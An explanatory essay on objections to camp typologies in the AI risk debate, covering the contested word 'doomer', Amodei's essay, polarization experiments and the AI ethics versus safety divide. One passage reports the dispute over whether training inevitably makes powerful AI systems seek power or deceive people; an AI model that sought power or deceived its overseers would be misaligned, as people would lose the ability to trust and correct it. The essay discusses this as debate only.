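# Objections to sorting people into camps in the AI risk debate

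## What a camp typology is and what people object to

A camp typology divides people in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) into named groups and assigns each group a set of beliefs. Journalists, researchers and bloggers have published many such typologies since 2023, usually to explain why people who all think AI matters disagree so sharply about what to do. Some of the people sorted have objected, either because the description was wrong or because they thought it made the disagreement worse.

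A few labels recur. "Doomer" is a contested word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A "booster" expects great benefits from AI and wants companies to build it fast. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are two overlapping research communities. Commentators usually describe AI ethics as the study of harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, and AI safety as the effort to prevent catastrophes from more powerful systems. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to stay under human control.

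Each label is associated with a belief package, which is a set of views on separate questions (how soon very capable AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, how far governments should regulate it) that people expect to find together. A belief package amounts to a worldview when shared assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence link the views in it.

### A label that fits badly

Critics have called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, a doomer. A doomer is, roughly, someone who believes that AI will probably end in disaster, that nobody can make it safe, and that development should therefore slow down or stop.

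In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (transcribed by Singju Post, 2025), Amodei said that the word made him very angry. He said he wanted the benefits of AI soon partly because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% over the next three or four years. He counted himself among the people most bullish about how fast AI will improve, though he saw a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years. He accepted that AI could endanger humanity as a whole but saw no evidence that people would be unable to control it. Still, he said he would want to slow down a lot if models got a few years ahead while safety techniques did not improve.

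Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei denied that AI turning against its makers was inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He still called it a real risk and thought the odds of coming through safely were good if people acted decisively. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 post he denied having been too negative about AI and noted that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow down the leading AI companies.

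A reader who knew only the label would correctly guess that Amodei worries about catastrophe and would be partly right about his views on slowing down, but would miss his hurry to get AI's benefits and his belief that people can make AI safe. This is flattening, which means describing a person by a group's typical beliefs when that person's own beliefs differ. Calling him a "booster" would flatten him too. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, found much in common between Amodei's remarks and the beliefs of Silicon Valley's techno-optimists, but in the same interview Amodei attacked investors who want no regulation of AI for ten years.

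Amodei accepts that some people are doomers. "I'm not, but there are doomers out there," he told Kantrowitz, meaning people who say they know that nobody can build AI safely. In his essay, he uses "doomerism" more broadly, for any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this usage a slur, or at least an attack on the person. It is also unclear how many people fit the narrower definition. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, observed that outside a handful of internet personalities, relatively few of those who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

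### Accuracy and effect

Disputes of this sort involve two questions, which people often argue about at the same time: whether the typology is accurate, and how publishing it affects the debate.

A typology can be inaccurate and still help. Someone who thinks everyone worried about AI has the same worry will learn something from a crude division between fear of losing control of machines and fear of biased hiring software, even though plenty of researchers fear both. But an accurate typology can do harm. Suppose a survey found that people in the debate fall into two clusters. Publishing the result would give each cluster a name, an opponent and a list of what its members think. A person who agreed with one cluster on seven questions out of ten might then start to change their views on the other three to match, or keep quiet about them.

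The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) explained how a model known to be false can be useful. His "ideal type" is a model that a researcher builds by exaggerating certain features of many cases and arranging them into a consistent whole. "Ideal" here means existing as an idea rather than perfect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber called such a model a utopia that could not be found anywhere in the world. The researcher compares a real case with the model and records the differences. Weber set out three ideal types of legitimate rule, based on a leader's charisma, on tradition and on legal rules. Democracy fits awkwardly among them, which the Encyclopedia counts as a gap in the scheme. But a historian who uses the types as Weber intended can also learn from the poor fit, because it points to what is distinctive about democracy.

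A classification of people is a stronger claim than a comparison with an ideal type. It assigns each person to a category, and it is wrong about anyone who lacks that category's defining properties. "Amodei is a doomer" is a classification. "Amodei shares the doomer's fear of catastrophe but thinks people can control AI" uses the doomer as an ideal type, a fixed reference point for comparison. If a writer intends only such comparisons but names living people as examples, readers will reasonably take the scheme for a classification.

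A typology of the AI debate faces a further difficulty because the people it describes, unlike Weber's medieval towns and craftsmen, can read it and change in response. Reification is treating a label made for convenience as a real group, so that people begin to act as members of it. Something similar has happened in party politics. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes a field experiment in which a mailing led Americans to identify with a party, and they then voted more like its other supporters.

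Reification can feed sorting, the process by which separate opinions and identities line up, so that fewer people hold mixed views. Sorting is easy to confuse with people becoming more extreme. Suppose 100 people are asked whether an AI catastrophe is likely and whether governments should restrict AI models that anyone can download, and half say yes to each question. If the two answers are unrelated, about 25 people say yes to both, 25 say no to both, and 50 give one yes and one no. After complete sorting, 50 say yes to both and 50 say no to both. A poll that asked about the questions one at a time would miss this change, because half still say yes to each. Political scientists have argued for years over which process they are seeing. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who use the same American survey data but disagree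 on whether voters moved apart or only matched their party to beliefs they already had.

The loss of the mixed group matters for practical reasons. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that low sorting leaves more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. These people help each group understand the other. Low sorting also makes any majority more likely to include members of any minority. Views on AI still cut across party lines to some extent. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes one group of conservatives who fear mass displacement of workers and rule by wealthy technology interests, and another who want AI built and deployed as quickly as possible.

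### The complaints and the defences

The complaint about flattening applies to many people, not only to a few awkward cases like Amodei. Bristow and colleagues list nine issues on which people in the debate disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. If each issue is treated as a yes-or-no question, there are 512 possible combinations of answers, and two camps with fixed views cover only two of them. Bristow and colleagues grant that the answers may well correlate, but they add that many people hold combinations that neither stereotype describes. Ordinary politics looks similar. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?* reports that only a minority of people hold views consistently at one end of the ideological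 spectrum.

Defenders can reply that the 512 combinations are not equally likely, because one belief often gives a reason for the next. Someone who thinks machines may soon escape human control has reason to think the matter urgent, to want money spent on it and to favour strong regulation. Even Bristow and colleagues, who reject the two-camp picture, treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as a root disagreement that leads to many others. Chalmers (2026), in *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, argues that evidence cannot settle what superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks) would be like, since nobody has seen it. People instead rely on prior commitments about what a mind is, how knowledge grows, how societies should act under uncertainty, whether intelligence brings values with it, and whether markets can absorb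 technological shocks. If so, it is not just chance that certain beliefs go together, though Chalmers classifies the questions in dispute and does not sort people into camps.

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave an older and less flattering explanation of why certain beliefs go together, in which logic plays only a small part. In his account, a few people combine ideas into a package, and everyone else learns which ideas belong in it, often without learning why. In the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left, and people argued for those just as well. Converse also warned against assuming that the supporters of a political elite share its tightly linked beliefs. Even if a typology describes prominent writers on AI correctly,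 we may therefore learn little from it about their readers.

Critics who worry about entrenched labels can concede all of this and still object. Once the names circulate, people can judge a proposal by which camp it came from, and changing one's mind starts to look like disloyalty. Disagreement with the other group's views then turns into dislike and distrust of the group itself, which is called affective polarization. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello finds signs of this in attitudes to AI itself, which have moved from preference towards a contest of good and evil. Amodei thinks AI risk became "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked" after 2023, but he blames the rhetoric of the loudest alarmists rather than the habit of labelling. His account therefore supports the critics' claim that the debate has polarized, but not their claim that labels are the cause.

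The reply is that politics requires sides. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Readers could either sign it or not, and more than 30,000 people signed. Converse noted that numbers lend legitimacy to demands in a democracy. People who want to be counted together also need some way to find each other. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Weber, partisans can still compromise, because they know that their own claims are partial. This is a good argument for naming a coalition around one measure, but a weaker one for naming a camp, since people can sign the same letter and agree about little else.

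Typologies also tend to hide shared ground, meaning claims or policies that people assigned to different camps both accept, because an author who wants to tell groups apart lists what separates them and leaves out what they agree on. Bristow and colleagues found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers support many of the same policy proposals, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. A reader who sees only the differences may develop false polarization, the belief that two groups are further apart than they are.

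A rough typology can still help newcomers, who often have no other guide to the debate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, presents its factions as a way to decode what people say, because the camps tend to describe their positions in different words. For example, some people use "safety" only for the risk of human extinction, while others object that a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it harms. Without a guide, a beginner could read both and not notice that they were talking about different things. Such a guide can also list the points on which the camps agree.

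### Three tests

Three tests help to tell a good typology from a bad one, and each case that follows can be put to them.

One test of a camp label is whether it predicts a person's other views. Converse called this "constraint", meaning how well someone who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the rest. The predicted views must not be part of the label's definition. If "doomer" means a person who expects catastrophe, finding that doomers expect catastrophe proves nothing. The label has to predict something else, such as their opinion of open models or of present-day bias.

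One test of a label is whether the people it describes accept it. If they reject it, that may be because the description is wrong or because the word is an insult, and Amodei seems to be angry for both reasons. Asking whether they would accept the same description under a neutral name helps separate the two. Acceptance can also mislead, since people sometimes put up with an inaccurate label if it flatters them.

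A typology can also be judged by what happened after it was published. The people described may have replied, the author may have made corrections, and others may have adopted the names for themselves or begun to cite the camps as established fact. This is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can rerun the debate without the typology, and a quarrel that broke out after publication might have happened anyway.

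## The word "doomer" and experiments on group labels

Nobody can rerun the AI debate without its labels, but psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which some people receive a group label, or read about two opposed groups, and others do not. People who object to the word "doomer" make definite predictions that can be compared with the results. They expect the word to make people reason worse about AI and to divide them into tribes.

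### The case against the word

Much of the argument over the word "doomer" has taken place on online forums, among people who are themselves worried about AI. The main objection is that the word treats a belief as an identity. Someone who thinks, on the evidence so far, that AI will probably kill everyone can change their mind next month, but if they are known as a doomer, doing so also means leaving a group. People who disagree become "non-doomers", whether or not they agree with each other about anything else. Opponents of the word add that AI is a bad subject for fixed identities because the evidence changes quickly. People also tend to share the views of those around them, which makes it easy to identify clusters of opinion and turn them into teams.

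Opponents also object to where the word "doomer" comes from. Outsiders use it more often than the people it describes do, and in most other settings, giving a group a name it did not choose would look hostile. The word also sounds like "boomer", as in "OK boomer", which younger people use to dismiss older ones, and internet users have drawn mocking caricatures whose names share the same ending. People who feel ridiculed are unlikely to discuss the evidence patiently.

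The word is also vague. One opponent had taken a doomer to be someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe (often written "p(doom)") above about 80%, but a few people they asked at a party gave several other definitions. This was a small, informal sample, but the disagreement is easy to understand because "doomer" can refer to a forecast, a gloomy temperament or a wish to stop building AI. A person can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. For example, a cheerful person can think catastrophe likely, and someone who puts the chance at 10% may still want a ban.

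The same opponents concede that plenty of people say "doomer" without malice, and that writers on social media need short words. Some people who work on AI safety in Berkeley have used it among themselves for what they regard as a real cluster of views. A group can also reclaim an insult. The rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning, seem not to mind "rats", which may have begun as a jibe. But reclaiming "doomer" would deal only with the mockery. A proud doomer's identity would still depend on a forecast, whereas a rationalist can change any particular forecast and remain a rationalist.

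Opponents of the word "doomer" prefer to state the belief, as in "people who put the chance of doom above 80%". They consider the phrase's length an advantage because it discourages writers from discussing people when they could discuss arguments. For writers who need a short term, they suggest "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it likely enough to worry about.

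Neither substitute satisfied everyone. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are pessimistic about AI by any ordinary standard, but both fiercely criticize predictions of doom. Other people said they used "doomer" to mean a set of beliefs that included more than pessimism. The people called doomers also have no agreed name for themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, came to think that "AI safety" had lost its meaning and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few others adopted. One defender of "doomer" said the available labels were either inaccurate or rude, and chose the rude one.

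That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish the word without replacing it, but it is a weaker defence of using the word in a long essay, which has room to describe what somebody believes. Another reply is that the choice of word hardly matters, because social media would divide people into tribes whatever they called each other.

Even a polite label can mislead if it makes separate people look like an organisation. A reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay critical of the people it names, objected to the idea of a single doomer movement. The reader saw more and more people realising what AI might do and reacting in different ways, and doubted that they could share one plan. If the reader is right, it makes little sense to say that "the doomers" had a strategy that failed, and calling them "AI pessimists" instead would not help.

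### Keeping one's identity small

Opponents of the word "doomer" take the idea that labels damage thinking from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. In *Keep Your Identity Small*, Graham (2009) tried to explain why online discussions of religion turn into religious arguments when discussions of baking or the programming language JavaScript do not. He rejected the explanation that religious and political questions have no definite answers, so nobody can be proved wrong, because some political questions, such as how much a policy will cost, do have answers and people quarrel over those just as badly.

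Graham's own explanation was that religion and politics become part of people's identity, and people cannot argue fruitfully about something that is part of who they are. Whether a topic causes trouble therefore depends on who is discussing it. A discussion of a battle goes badly if citizens of the countries that fought it are present, but nobody today knows which side to take in a Bronze Age battle. Some programming languages may well be better than others, but programmers who identify with one fight over the question, while those who don't can discuss it usefully. Graham wrote, "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," and advised letting as few things as possible into one's identity.

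He allowed a possible exception for "scientist", since a scientist is committed to following the evidence rather than to any particular conclusion. "Doomer" and "booster" do not qualify, though "forecaster" might.

Graham's argument doesn't quite fit the way opponents of "doomer" use it, though. He was writing about labels that people give themselves, and Amodei, who rejects "doomer", never made it part of his identity. A label given by others could still do harm, either because the person labelled backs away from reasonable worries to escape it or because other people stop listening to them, but Graham described neither process. He also offered no data for his argument.

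Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, accepts that people become defensive when someone challenges their identity. But in *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*, he replied to Graham that identity is an unavoidable part of life, so pretending it does not exist does not solve the problem. On this view, people in the AI debate will identify with something whatever anyone advises, and they would do better to take pride in how they reach conclusions than in the conclusions themselves.

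### "Doomerism" in Amodei's essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Early in the essay, Amodei asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both quasi-religious thinking and the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. In a footnote, he presents this as the counterpart of his earlier advice not to treat the benefits of AI as a prophecy of salvation. Up to this point, "doomerism" is a fault in how someone thinks about the danger, and a person with any estimate of that danger could have it.

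Later in the essay, Amodei says many who adopt doomerism claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seek power or deceive people. He thinks this claim rests on hidden assumptions, an important one being that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal "monomaniacally". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called it a common misconception that the argument depends on this assumption. Yudkowsky explained that he and others described a machine with one goal because the mechanics are easier to follow. He said a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous.

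Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted both replies, considered Amodei's version a clear straw man. It looks like the kind of oversimplification that Amodei resents when others do it to him. In his defence, he wrote "many", not "all", and some people may well hold the view he describes. But he did not say who they were, so they are less able to protest that the description is wrong than people named in a typology. Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, saw this as part of a wider strategy in which AI companies portray their critics as crazy without making clear which critics they mean.

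The two sides are closer than the word "doomer" suggests. Amodei accepts what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimists' argument, which holds that AI systems behave unpredictably, that some of the resulting behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this could endanger humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this so modest as to be obvious. They still disagree about how likely disaster is if people do nothing special to prevent it and about how much to give up to avoid it, but neither question has much to do with religion.

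Amodei and Zvi Mowshowitz also disagree about what caused the backlash after 2023. Amodei blames the loudest alarmists, while Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, along with the passage of time, because people took the absence of deaths so far as evidence that the warnings were overblown. Mowshowitz admits that his own side made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter. He also points out that religious language is common on the other side, where the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI the Philosopher's Stone. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz offers evidence that would distinguish between these causes.

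Calling other people doomers can also help the speaker, who can look moderate by naming an extreme on each side. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a summary of the essay with three million views presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

### What a trivial label can do

Opponents of the word "doomer" assume that a name can create loyalty where there was little before. The best-known evidence for this comes from Bristol, where the psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people favour a group. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) removed the usual motives for discrimination. Their subjects had no existing hostility towards the other group and nothing to gain for themselves.

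The subjects were schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The first experiment used 64 of them, in groups of eight, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The second used 48, according to Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. The boys guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings they preferred from a selection by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group". He believed his group reflected his answers, but the experimenters had assigned him at random. He did not know who else was in his group.

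Each boy then divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by their group, by choosing from a table of paired amounts. Suppose one option gives 7 points to a member of his own group and 1 to a member of the other, and another gives them 19 and 25. The second gives both recipients more, but only the first puts his own group ahead. The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the two groups' combined total.

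Later work has mostly upheld the result. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found favouritism in every country they studied, though its size varied a good deal. Overall, the odds that a participant would make a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient belonged to their own group. At that ratio, people who were generous to outsiders half the time would be generous to their own group about 82% of the time. In most countries, generous people discriminated more than selfish ones.

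Tajfel's experiments support one part of the case against labels. Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded that people can behave as members of a group without an open conflict of interests, though such a conflict is often enough to make them do so. But the boys in the experiments were sharing out money, and nobody asked them to defend an opinion. Giving more to one's own side also does not show dislike of the other side.

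Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also summarise a review of four decades of such studies, which found that discrimination increased when experimenters presented group membership as chosen or gave members a sense of common fate. Loyalty should therefore be stronger among people who adopt the word "doomer" than among those who are called it by others. This prediction is closer to Graham's argument than to the forum complaint. Discrimination also increased when experimenters led people to see the other group as immoral, and decreased when experimenters emphasised equality.

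### Effects on opinions

Does a picture of two opposed camps make people's own opinions more extreme? Two American experiments gave opposite answers.

In *American politics is contentious but the public is not as polarized* (2014), the political scientist Douglas Ahler first measured how much people misjudge political divisions, using a 2013 survey of 2,444 California voters. A random half placed themselves on two seven-point scales, one about the government's role in welfare and the other about protecting the environment at the expense of growth. The other half guessed where Californian liberals and conservatives would place themselves. Liberals overestimated the distance between the two groups by 0.4 points on the first scale and 0.9 on the second, and conservatives by 1.3 and 1.1. Both groups exaggerated how extreme their own side was as well as the other, while moderates' guesses were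 about right.

This is false polarization, and Ahler then tested whether it affects people's own views. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, he told some participants where liberals and conservatives really stood on three broad topics and asked others to guess. Everyone then answered six policy questions, and those who had been told the real positions gave answers that were on average 8% more moderate. Ahler argues that people base their own views partly on what they think others believe, so an exaggerated idea of their peers' views makes their own more extreme. By the same reasoning, a typology that exaggerates the distance between two camps could widen the real distance between them.

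Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, gave people a description of a divided public. They first studied how newspapers write about polarization, using a sample of 328 articles from election years between 2000 and 2012. Journalists increasingly described polarization as a general condition, and about a quarter of the relevant articles contained rude remarks about the other party. Nearly 70% of the news stories the researchers rechecked illustrated polarization through individual people rather than statistics alone.

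They then wrote two articles in this style and assigned 1,587 people from a nationally representative sample to read one of them or a third article about a television programme. One political article described an electorate that was deeply divided, hostile and unwilling to compromise. The other described voters as mostly moderate. Participants then gave their own views on issues such as immigration and taxes on investment profits, and said what a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would want.

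Readers of the article about division saw the parties as 3.6% further apart than readers of the moderate article did, though a gap of that size would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Their own answers were 4.5% less extreme. Levendusky and Malhotra think the people described in the article served as an "anti-cue", an example of how not to be, because most Americans like to think of themselves as open-minded and shift away from angry partisans when they read about them.

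Correcting the belief that the public is divided made people more moderate in one experiment, and encouraging that belief made them more moderate in the other. Levendusky and Malhotra suggest two reasons for the conflict. Ahler's participants had volunteered for political surveys and were probably more political than most people. He also gave them figures directly, so they may have adjusted their answers to suit a researcher who seemed to want moderation. The first reason applies to his Mechanical Turk experiment but not to the California poll, which was designed to represent the state's voters. Both effects may also be real, since people could treat an average position on a scale as a norm to follow and also want to avoid resembling an unpleasant partisan.

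The shift towards the centre was also uneven. Levendusky and Malhotra explained in The Monkey Cage (2014), a political science blog, that it occurred mostly among people who were already near the middle, while people on the wings did not move. They doubted that media coverage was shrinking polarization, but they also denied that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Effects on dislike

The evidence on dislike is more consistent. To measure affective polarization, researchers may ask people to rate the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, or ask how they would feel if a relative married one of its supporters.

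The readers whose opinions became more moderate in Levendusky and Malhotra's experiment also came to dislike the other party more. Those who had read about division rated the other party's supporters 3.6 degrees lower on the thermometer than readers of the moderate article did, and were 7.3% more likely to give them a zero. They were also less comfortable having friends in the other party and, when asked what they disliked about it, listed 0.32 more things on average. A poll about only taxes and immigration would have picked up the more moderate opinions but missed the increased dislike.

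A follow-up experiment suggests that the damage comes from readers taking an unpleasant individual for an average party member. Readers of the article about division felt angrier, sadder and less hopeful about the people representing both parties, by about 1.4 points on a four-point scale for the other party's representative and about 0.4 points for their own. They also saw these hostile figures as more typical of their parties than readers of the other article saw the conciliatory ones.

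Ahler and Sood (2017) show in *The Parties in our Heads* how wrong such judgements can be. They asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups commonly associated with it. On average, respondents guessed that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was about 6%) and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (the true figure was 2%). People were wrong about their own party too, though less so. For seven of the eight groups, those who followed political news most closely made the largest errors.

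These errors survived several checks. Ahler and Sood paid some people for accurate answers, made others give percentages that added up to 100, and told others how common each group was in the whole population. None of this removed the exaggeration. They explain it by the way people form stereotypes. A trait becomes typical of a group, in people's minds, when this ratio is high:

Pr(trait | member of the group) ÷ Pr(trait | not a member of the group)

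The ratio measures how well a trait distinguishes a group, not how common the trait is within it. Suppose 10% of people worried about an AI catastrophe think extinction is certain, and only 0.5% of everyone else does. The ratio is 20, so certainty about extinction will seem typical of the worried, although 90% of them do not hold that view. An author who sorts people by what separates them will tend to pick traits like this.

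Ahler and Sood tested whether learning the actual make-up of the other party reduces dislike of it. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 1,036 and 821 participants, they told some people the facts, asked others only to estimate them, and left a third group alone until later. Party supporters who learned the facts were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the third group to place a typical opponent at the extreme end of a policy scale. They also felt about 6 points warmer towards the other party. But those who only made an estimate felt nearly as warm, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. Ahler and Sood suspect that writing down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is.

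The second experiment measured social distance, meaning how unhappy people would be to have opponents as relatives, colleagues or neighbours. Learning the facts reduced it by only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, even though the average error in people's beliefs about the other party fell from 27.7 points to 6.1. This fits the view of Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) that hostility between the parties comes partly from misjudging the other side's voters, but it suggests that misjudgment accounts for only a small part of the hostility. Ahler and Sood describe their effects as relatively small.

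### From parties to AI

The results about dislike are the most relevant to "doomer", but they depend on people having a side. Levendusky and Malhotra left independents out of their main analysis, and Ahler and Sood found almost no effect on social distance among people who leaned towards neither party. Most readers of an article about AI camps belong to none of them, so they may come away with a distorted idea of the debate but no particular hostility. The risk of hostility is greater for researchers, campaigners and company staff who already recognise themselves in one of the descriptions, and they are also the people who have to negotiate with each other.

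American parties are much older than the AI camps and have members, candidates and elections. Party loyalties are hard to shift, and a single newspaper article can add little to what people already feel. The AI camps are also looser. They might harden more easily, as Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys suggest, or they might dissolve when the debate moves on. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show which.

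Levendusky and Malhotra's idea of an anti-cue is also relevant to the dispute between Amodei and his critics. If unpleasant examples drive readers away, the loudest alarmists of 2023 and 2024 may well have turned people against concern about AI, as Amodei believes. But in the experiment, the researchers chose those examples and presented them as ordinary voters. A writer who introduces worry about AI through its most extreme advocates does something similar, and Amodei comes close to doing this in his pages on doomerism.

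These studies recorded opinions, feelings and gifts of money. None measured the quality of anyone's reasoning, so they don't test the prediction that labels make people think less clearly. A person can dislike opponents more and still judge an argument about AI correctly, although they may be less willing to read it.

A direct test would give some people an article about "doomers" and others the same article about "people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%", then separately measure readers' own estimates of that chance and their warmth towards the people described. Deciding beforehand who belongs to which camp is harder. Americans can name their party without mentioning tax policy, but an AI camp usually consists of people who gave similar answers about AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) raises this problem about an earlier survey that divided the public into enthusiasts, sceptics and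 the indecisive. Those groups were bound to differ in their attitudes to AI because the survey used those attitudes to define them. A stronger test would group people by their broader values, leaving out AI, and check whether the same camps appear.

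## AI ethics and AI safety as a false binary or a real divide

AI ethics and AI safety are the closest thing to political parties among researchers who study AI's dangers, though neither has formal members. People who study the division disagree about whether it is a caricature, a split within one community, or a gap between two groups that never belonged together.

### The pause letter

AI ethics and AI safety researchers had been at odds for years, but their quarrel became widely visible in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter and the press covered it. Some of the strongest criticism of the letter came from researchers who also wanted to protect society from AI. According to Bristow and colleagues, these critics thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

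The letter calling for a moratorium can also be read as evidence of agreement. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites broad support for the moratorium as a sign that both communities object to unrestrained AI development. Both readings can be right, because a signature does not show why someone signed. Someone who wanted a pause because of biased hiring software could sign only by endorsing a warning about catastrophe.

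### Two stereotypes and the people behind them

Bristow and colleagues published their paper in December 2023 and revised it in September 2024. They call the two stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to mark them as caricatures. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, but here the word stands for AI safety in general.) They ask readers short of time to skip the description of the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking.

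In the caricature, people in the Ethics camp care mainly about discrimination, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. They trace these problems to society and dismiss recent excitement about AI as hype. People in the Alignment camp care mainly about human extinction, which they treat as a technical problem of writing human goals into code. They think the excitement is justified, and they are motivated by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good, and by longtermism, the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive today.

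Ethics researchers also complain that the Alignment community is wealthy, homogeneous and good at recruiting students, and that it takes over conversations about regulation. Alignment researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and rely on insults, such as calling it a fetish. The dispute was heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and thanked none of their reviewers by name.

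Critics object to nearly every name for the two sides. "Near term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long term" makes the other side sound far-sighted, although some of the harms it worries about could arrive within a decade. "Ethics" is a poor label for only one side, because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, and "safety" is too narrow when it refers only to extinction. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, since few people would call a machine's unfair rejection of their job application a misalignment. Because none of the common names is neutral, it is hard to tell whether people reject the label or the description of their views.

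Bristow and colleagues accept that the groups differ in their values as well as on whether anyone will build AI that people cannot control. Alignment research mostly expresses utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations. Ethics research gives priority to people who already carry most of society's burdens. The groups also disagree about what developers can do. Social problems are harder to solve than technical ones, yet the people who see AI's problems as social believe developers can do something about them, while those who see the problems as technical doubt that developers will succeed.

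Much of this resembles the caricature and carries the same two names, so the stereotypes may describe the average member of each group fairly well. Bristow and colleagues reject judging individuals by that average, and they give examples of people who fit neither stereotype. They do not count how many such people there are, which would take a survey of individual beliefs.

Some of the claimed common ground between AI ethics and AI safety is thin, since almost anyone would say that they want responsible AI. The agreement about path dependence is more substantial, as both groups seem to think that flaws designed into AI now will be hard to reverse later. Both also blame competitive pressure and limited accountability for the harm that algorithms do, so they have a common opponent in AI companies.

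### Sorting and how to resist it

Bristow and colleagues object to the binary for its effects as well as its inaccuracy. They say division weakened societies' responses to climate change and Covid-19, and they describe sorting as a recognised risk factor for destructive conflict. If people accept the stereotypes, they may start to conform to them, and political parties may then adopt the two sides and leave regulation deadlocked. The experiments on American voters give stronger evidence that dislike increases than that opinions become more extreme. In 2024, the divide had not yet become part of party politics, and people on both the left and the right took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

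They suggest five remedies. Institutions such as governments can assign each concern to a separate team, so that nobody has to decide which one matters more. People from different groups can work together on particular measures, as they did in open letters asking the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act and asking companies to protect independent researchers who test their systems. Researchers can turn disputed claims into empirical questions, for example by measuring whether AI makes bioterrorism easier. The public can take part in decisions about AI through projects such as the Alignment Assemblies. Finally, individuals can act as "surprising validators", people who support a view that others expect them to oppose.

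Surprising validators matter partly because of pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately doubt its position but keep quiet because each thinks they are alone. One person who speaks up can show the rest that others share their doubts. Bristow and colleagues give examples of such statements from both sides but do not measure whether they change anyone's mind. An ethics researcher grants that not all the excitement about AI is snake oil, and safety researchers criticise colleagues for being dismissive of present harms. The remedy also depends on the labels it is meant to weaken, because an admission surprises people only if they already know which side the speaker is on.

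### Bender's objection to "schism"

Emily Bender's July 2023 essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* argues that the usual account of the divide makes AI ethics and AI safety seem too closely related. Calling the divide a schism implies that the two were once a single group, and Bender denies that kinship. Bristow and colleagues cite her essay for some of the harshest charges against Alignment, including that its concerns are rooted in eugenics and that its work contains nothing of value.

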